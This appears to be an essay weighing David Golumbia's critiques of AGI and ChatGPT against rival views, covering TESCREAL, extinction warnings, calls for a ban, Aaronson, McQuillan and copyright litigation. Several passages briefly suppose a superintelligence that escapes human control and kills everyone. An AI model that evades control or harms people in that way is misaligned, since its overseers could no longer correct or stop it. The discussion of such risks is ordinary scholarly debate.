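*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes Gebru and Torres's claim that the values behind much of the drive for AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve populations by controlling who had children. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics, the second of which hoped to improve people through technology, and argue that transhumanism carried its ideas into the other TESCREAL movements. They think racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive among the people building AGI, and that these people produce systems that harm marginalized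 groups and use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.

Golumbia pointed to a belief that two groups share, whereas Gebru and Torres claim that one group's ideas descend from the other's. Their claim is historical, so letters, memberships and funding records can confirm or refute parts of it. Two other scholars reached similar conclusions by different arguments. Ali (2019), a lecturer in computing at the Open University, connects talk of existential risk from AI to what he calls "White Crisis", a modern racial anxiety with older religious roots. Katz (2020) argues in *Artificial Whiteness* that the concept of artificial intelligence both serves and imitates the logic of white supremacy.

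Some critics doubt that the seven movements belong together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* mocks the "tenuous series" of steps by which Gebru links Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to white supremacy. *Unsocial Intelligence* is much friendlier to Gebru and Torres, but includes them among the sceptics who risk making ideas about AGI look more uniform than they are.

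Writers also disagree about longtermism's origins. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a defence of longtermism on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that many past utopians were racists but traces effective altruism to the philosopher Peter Singer and to work on global poverty. Gleiberman instead traces it to an online subculture around transhumanists such as Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Both origins may be real, in which case calling longtermism a branch of eugenics takes account of only one of them.

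Even if nobody disputed the origins of these ideas, that would not show that a claim about risk is false. Intelligence testing is a useful comparison. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* points out that Alfred Binet invented the IQ test in France to find struggling pupils who needed extra help, and that he thought intelligence could change. If benign origins were enough to clear an idea, Binet's intentions would count in favor of race science, which nobody on Golumbia's side would accept. They judge IQ testing by what people later did with it and by whether the claims made for it are true, and AGI should be judged the same way.

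The best evidence for the charge of eugenics comes from what people in these movements say now. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, evidently by Torres, quotes Yudkowsky comparing a child deliberately left unenhanced, in a future where enhancement is available, to "a very crippled child". Yudkowsky also said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed their lives, though he insisted that nobody faces such a choice. In both remarks, Yudkowsky ranks possible beings by their abilities, and disabled readers have good reason to object. But he doesn't rank races, so the remarks are better evidence for Gebru and Torres's charge of ableism than for Golumbia's charge of white supremacy.

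The same article nevertheless agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone on Earth. Its author finds Yudkowsky's vision of the future repellent but accepts his main factual claim for reasons unrelated to eugenics. A system that could outmanoeuvre people in every important way might destroy them incidentally, as builders destroy ant colonies. Whether this is right depends on how such a system would behave, which the history of transhumanism cannot show.

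Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they write that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A tester of medical software knows which patients and errors to check, but there is no such list for a system meant to do anything. AI companies can answer that they test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but a model could pass every such test and still fail in some use that nobody had thought to check. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a well-defined scope instead.

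### Whose interests the idea of AGI serves

A defender of Golumbia could set aside whether the warnings are true and ask who benefits from them. Katz asks who profits from the idea that the age of AI has arrived. Crary (2026) calls longtermism the "main ideological instrument" with which big AI companies launder their reputations. If AGI could benefit huge numbers of future people, building it looks like philanthropy and the companies' profits look like a by-product. Gleiberman similarly argues that longtermism reflects the financial interests of effective altruism's major funders.

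This reply is closer to Golumbia's account of cyberlibertarianism than to his essay on AGI. It requires only that Yudkowsky's ideas help some people gain power at others' expense, not that he share any belief with the far right. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a way this could happen. Talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build it, another supposedly will, and this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already affecting their citizens.

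The reply is more promising because researchers can test it. They can look for rules that a government dropped or delayed because of a supposed race to AGI, and then find out which firms gained. But evidence that firms gained wouldn't show that the forecasts of AGI are wrong. A company that builds sea walls profits from forecasts of floods, and those forecasts may still be correct. The company's interest is a good reason to consult forecasters it doesn't pay.

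Longtermism also doesn't always favour the companies. Someone who cares most about the far future might conclude that AGI should arrive quickly, so that its benefits start sooner, or that nobody should build it, because it might cause extinction. Crary's charge fits the first conclusion well but the second badly, since a ban would end the companies' main project.

### What recent AI progress changes

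In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No AI system could do anything comparable in 2019, when Golumbia gave the interview.

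If AGI is defined by the tasks a machine can do, the proof makes it much harder to dismiss AGI as a fantasy. It also weakens the reassurance in the Truthdig article that superintelligence was not close. Kurzweil's general expectation of very rapid progress in computing now looks much less like crankery. But progress in mathematics doesn't make it more likely that people will be able to live as long as they want, as he also predicted.

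Whether Golumbia is right that the popular idea of AI is incoherent depends on what people mean by it. If they mean that a machine could produce a correct proof of a famous conjecture, the idea was coherent, because a machine working with a mathematician has done so. If they mean that having a mind is just running the right program, the proof doesn't support them, and Putnam's thought experiment about water is as much a problem for that view as it was in the 1970s. The proof also doesn't show that intelligence is a single quantity, because a model that is good at both mathematics and translation may have learned many separate skills from its training.

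The political questions also remain open, because no mathematical proof can show whether a private company should control such a system or how much say the public should have. If anything, Golumbia's older argument about relative power becomes more pressing as the systems improve, because a firm that owns a capable model and decides who may use it can probably gain more from it than its customers.

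### Warnings of extinction and calls for a ban

The Truthdig article responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI. They want the world to stop companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind from building superintelligence. According to the article, they would accept military action to prevent it, even at the risk of a nuclear war that killed billions.

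Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a ban is hard to call cyberlibertarian. Golumbia said in a talk, quoted in Paris's *Remembering David Golumbia* (2023), that the ideology leads people to "fight government regulation", but Yudkowsky and Soares want about as much regulation of one technology as a government could impose. Their position doesn't affect the argument of the 2019 essay, since someone can hold objectionable views about intelligence and still want the state to close an industry down. It does count against the label from his last book, and anyone who applies both criticisms to the same people should say which one they mean.

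Yudkowsky and Soares don't oppose the technology forever. The Truthdig article quotes a 2024 MIRI report which says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. The article calls for a permanent ban, partly because no one could keep a self-improving system under control for long. The two sides disagree about the future, but for now both would ask a legislature for nearly the same law.

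Many critics still think that warnings of extinction help the industry. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that the threat of apocalypse drives members of the TESCREAL movements to develop AGI first. Salon (2024) makes a similar charge about Jaan Tallinn, who calls AGI the biggest risk of the century. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky himself has helped the industry. According to Arc, he introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, and Altman has joked that Yudkowsky sped AGI up.

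This evidence is strong against people who warn about AGI while building or funding it, but weaker against those who now want governments to stop the work. Yudkowsky's earlier warnings may have accelerated AGI by making it sound important, but that unintended effect doesn't show that a ban would benefit the companies it would close.

Silva also complains that concern about extinction draws attention away from present dangers. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, think that both the hopes for AGI and the fears of it distract from who is responsible for AI systems. Silva tried to measure the problem by using a language model to sort 69,290 papers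 from ten AI conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking research on ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race.

The method partly explains those striking numbers. The model had to put each paper in exactly one category, and the definition of ethics research included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally have counted as ethics. The growth of safety research also doesn't show that it took anything away from research on discrimination. To show that, Silva would need evidence that money, staff or political attention moved from one to the other.

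Silva has firmer evidence in AI companies' own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that should make a company add safeguards or hold a model back. They concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most don't list racial discrimination among those dangers. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination, so the other companies could have included it too. The omission supports a complaint against the companies, which chose which harms would count, much more than one against campaigners who want governments to make that choice instead.

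## The argument that ChatGPT should not exist

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Golumbia published a short essay on Medium, "ChatGPT Should Not Exist". Few writers have discussed it. The notes for *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism w/ Chris Gilliard*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us about Golumbia's last book, give only the essay's title and month. Gilliard, who co-wrote an essay on surveillance with Golumbia, calls himself an "AI abolitionist" in another podcast, *Artificial Intelligence, Abolition, and Luxury Surveillance*, and has never used a language model. His position is close to the essay's title, but the notes for neither podcast explain Golumbia's argument.

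The fullest second-hand account is *Teaching Without Computers* (2026), a talk in which Bradley Fest, a professor of English, quotes several passages. According to Fest, Golumbia was responding to a tweet that Sam Altman of OpenAI had posted ten days earlier: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and describes a program that strings likely words together without meaning anything by them.

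Golumbia reasoned that if a stochastic parrot means nothing by its text, Altman was telling everyone that they mean nothing by theirs. He called this nihilism. He wrote that the despair generative AI causes among creative workers "is the point". He linked that despair to the "politics of cultural despair", the historian Fritz Stern's phrase, which he associated with the rise of fascism. He concluded that such programs are not "the kinds of things that someone who cares about human life would build".

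Golumbia infers a lot from nine words. Altman may have meant what Golumbia took him to mean, but he may instead have meant that "stochastic parrot" is a poor insult, because people also learn language by picking up patterns and still mean things by what they say. On that reading, he was expressing a higher opinion of the machine without lowering his opinion of people. Golumbia's inference works only if Altman accepted that a stochastic parrot means nothing by what it says, and someone defending ChatGPT had good reason to reject that.

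The tweet does sound like a one-line statement of computationalism, which may be why it struck Golumbia so forcefully. But even if Altman is a nihilist, engineers who believed the opposite could have built the same program from the same text. To condemn the program itself, a critic would have to show that it harms the people who use it or compete with it. The passages Fest quotes contain no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted creative workers to despair. A simpler explanation for their despair is that they expect to lose work.

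Fest tries to supply the missing account of how ChatGPT affects its users. He thinks that earlier media extended a person's abilities, whereas a language model extends only the text it learned from, so a student who submits its output has not made anything. In the 2023–24 academic year, he reported a fifth of his students for breaches of academic integrity. In spring 2026, he moved all written assignments into the classroom, on paper. He had to cut about a third of the content from two courses, but his grading time fell by about 40 per cent and students told him that they concentrated better. The strongest students complained that they had no time to revise. This evidence comes from one semester at one college, and the students knew what their teacher hoped to hear. It suggests that a writing class can do well without ChatGPT, which is a much smaller claim than Golumbia's.

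### Refusing a product instead of repairing it

Golumbia objects to building ChatGPT at all, so OpenAI could not satisfy him by improving it. If it is wrong to build a machine on the idea that nobody means anything, making the machine more accurate does not change that. Most other critics of AI want a better product. When they complain that ChatGPT gives false answers or helps students cheat, OpenAI can respond with more training, stricter filters or a way of detecting its output.

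The claim that ChatGPT should not exist could mean that engineers should not have built it, that the public should not use it, or that governments should not permit it. The passages that Fest quotes are mostly about the builders, while Golumbia's last book is about governments. Logos quotes his warning that cyberlibertarianism weakens their power "to choose which technologies fit their vision of a healthy society". Together, the essay and the book suggest that a legislature may properly decide it doesn't want ChatGPT at all, however well it works. This is an inference, because the book has no serious discussion of AI.

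Golumbia's book defends the right to refuse a technology, but having that right doesn't give anyone a reason to use it. If a parliament debated ChatGPT, listened to the objections and voted to allow it, the process would meet the book's standard, but the result would still be wrong according to his essay.

The essay's moral claim doesn't justify a ban either. Publishers are free to sell novels that portray life as meaningless, and a government that banned them for that view would be suppressing an opinion. A legislature would therefore need to point to a harm, such as lost livelihoods or students who never learn to write. Those harms are ordinary reasons for regulation, but a government might reduce them without banning the product.

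### Aaronson's case for waiting

Two months later, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, took up almost the same question in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). At OpenAI he was developing a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that would let software recognize its text. The watermark was a typical attempt to fix a problem with the technology, but he said he wanted to ask something more basic. His post doesn't mention Golumbia. He was responding to people who had told him that OpenAI was gambling with humanity's future, and to critics who worried about bias, misinformation and corporate greed.

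He wanted the models to exist mainly out of curiosity. For the first time, people could hold an intelligent conversation with something other than each other, and he wanted to see what they could learn from it. He added that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He thought wonder should outweigh fear until the harm reached at least 0.001 per cent of what society accepts from cars, power saws and toasters.

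Aaronson also worried that governments would need force to ban something that many people want, and he cited the surveillance and imprisonment that came with the war on drugs. He added that campaigners can be certain and still be wrong. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure that they were saving the world, but in his view they made it burn more fossil fuel.

Golumbia's objection was never about injuries, so the comparison with toasters doesn't address it. The comparison also relies on a count from ChatGPT's first three months. The argument about enforcement is a better reply, because anyone who says that a product should not exist should explain how to get rid of it, and the passages Fest quotes don't. But that argument is weaker against a company than against drug users, because a government that wanted to close a commercial chatbot would be dealing with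 a few firms that have offices and bank accounts, at least until people could run equally good models on their own computers.

Aaronson had a sharper complaint about critics who call GPT a defective product and also want it shut down as a menace. He could respect the view that it was dangerous because it worked so well, but calling it both defective and dangerous seemed to him to show contempt for ordinary users, whom the experts expected to be fooled. Golumbia can hold both views consistently. A forged banknote is worthless, and a better forgery does more damage. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's text is empty can say the same about it without assuming that users are stupid, since even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a letter.

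Aaronson hoped for a future model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. This strengthens his case for curiosity but doesn't settle the dispute with Golumbia, who could answer that a company might build a system for mathematics without selling the public a machine that writes their essays. In practice the same general models do both, so a law would have to distinguish between uses of a single model.

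### McQuillan's case for resistance

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, reached a conclusion much nearer to Golumbia's, also without mentioning him (McQuillan 2023). He calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" because it guesses plausible words regardless of whether they are true. He thinks improvement makes this worse, since errors are harder to spot in more fluent text. He also calls Altman's remark about parrots nihilism, and adds that the elites apply it to everyone except themselves.

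But his case depends far less on that remark than Golumbia's does. McQuillan argues that companies and governments are prepared to spend so much on the technology because they want something good enough to replace workers or, more importantly, to make their jobs less secure. Commentators said that ChatGPT would reduce staff workloads, but he expected employers to use it to cut the number of staff. He also points to the workers in Kenya who earned two dollars an hour labelling obscene material so that the model could learn to avoid it. None of this requires knowing what Altman believes about meaning, and researchers can check much of it against payrolls and contracts.

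Some of McQuillan's other points have aged badly. He complained that language models could draw only on their training data and could not cite sources, but many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, write that humanities scholars often type in a prompt, get a foolish answer and judge the whole technology by it. Critics of image generators made much of hands with too many fingers until newer models drew hands correctly. Offert and Dhaliwal still think that these systems' failures go deeper than a few examples can show, and that criticism of a probabilistic system needs more than one sample.

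McQuillan's argument about work holds up best by this test, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can replace more people. Golumbia's argument also holds up as models improve, but only because no error rate could be evidence for or against it.

McQuillan wants to resist AI through people's councils and forms of production that start from what communities need. He shows little faith in governments, which he sees as buying AI to cut welfare. Golumbia, by contrast, relies in his book on governments to refuse AI. If McQuillan is right about why governments want AI, Golumbia's remedy depends on institutions that have a motive not to carry it out.

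### Free data and the courts

Galloway separately argues in his 2024 review that generative AI fits the thesis of *Cyberlibertarianism*, even though Golumbia left AI out. He says the subject would have made a long book much longer, which is probably the right explanation for the omission. He considers current AI inherently cyberlibertarian because it needs enormous stockpiles of "putatively free data" that copyright and ownership don't restrict. Companies get this data by appealing to fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

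Galloway calls this corporate theft of common resources. He cites the programmer Richard Stallman's slogan that free software is free as in "free speech", not as in "free beer", and says AI companies have turned the speech into beer and kept it for themselves. Goodlad, in *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, also applies Golumbia's term to generative AI and lists the "looting of intellectual property" among its harms. Her example is Microsoft, which added its Copilot chatbot to her copy of Word without asking her. This shows a company ignoring its customers' wishes, which is different from escaping government oversight.

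Since Galloway wrote, American courts have begun to rule on whether companies may take the data:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that the company had bought. Downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but only because they had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.
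- Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).
- In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival's database. The court held that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI.

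The lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft over ChatGPT were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

Alsup's ruling on training supports much of Galloway's argument. It allows a company that buys one copy of a book to train a model on it and sell the model without paying the author anything more. The pirated library supports his argument even more strongly, because Anthropic took the books first and faced the law afterwards. But Anthropic then had to pay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fair use has become a general licence to take. Chhabria's reasoning could make the data even more expensive if later plaintiffs bring the evidence that he found missing. However, the settlement binds only its parties, and the two trial judges disagree, so the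 law remains unsettled for other companies and authors.

Relying on fair use is also a weak reason to call the companies cyberlibertarian. Congress wrote the rule into the Copyright Act and judges apply it, so a firm that argues for fair use in court and obeys the judgment accepts democratic oversight, even if it wins. The label fits better when a company copies first and counts on being too big to stop. Golumbia defines cyberlibertarianism by that attitude to government, whereas Galloway objects to who ends up with the money.

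Copyright would be an odd remedy for that complaint. Galloway thinks the left should want goods that everyone can share without paying, and he lists freedom from private property among its aims. Copyright is a form of private property, and enforcing it more strictly would send money to authors and publishers, but the company would still own the model. Taxing AI firms to fund public libraries, or putting some of the models under public ownership, would answer his objection more directly.

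Golumbia argues that ChatGPT should not exist, but no plausible result in these cases would get rid of it. If the writers who sued won everything, the companies would have to license their data, which the richest of them could best afford. OpenAI could then sell a version of ChatGPT for which it had paid every writer, and Golumbia's reason for opposing it would still apply in full.
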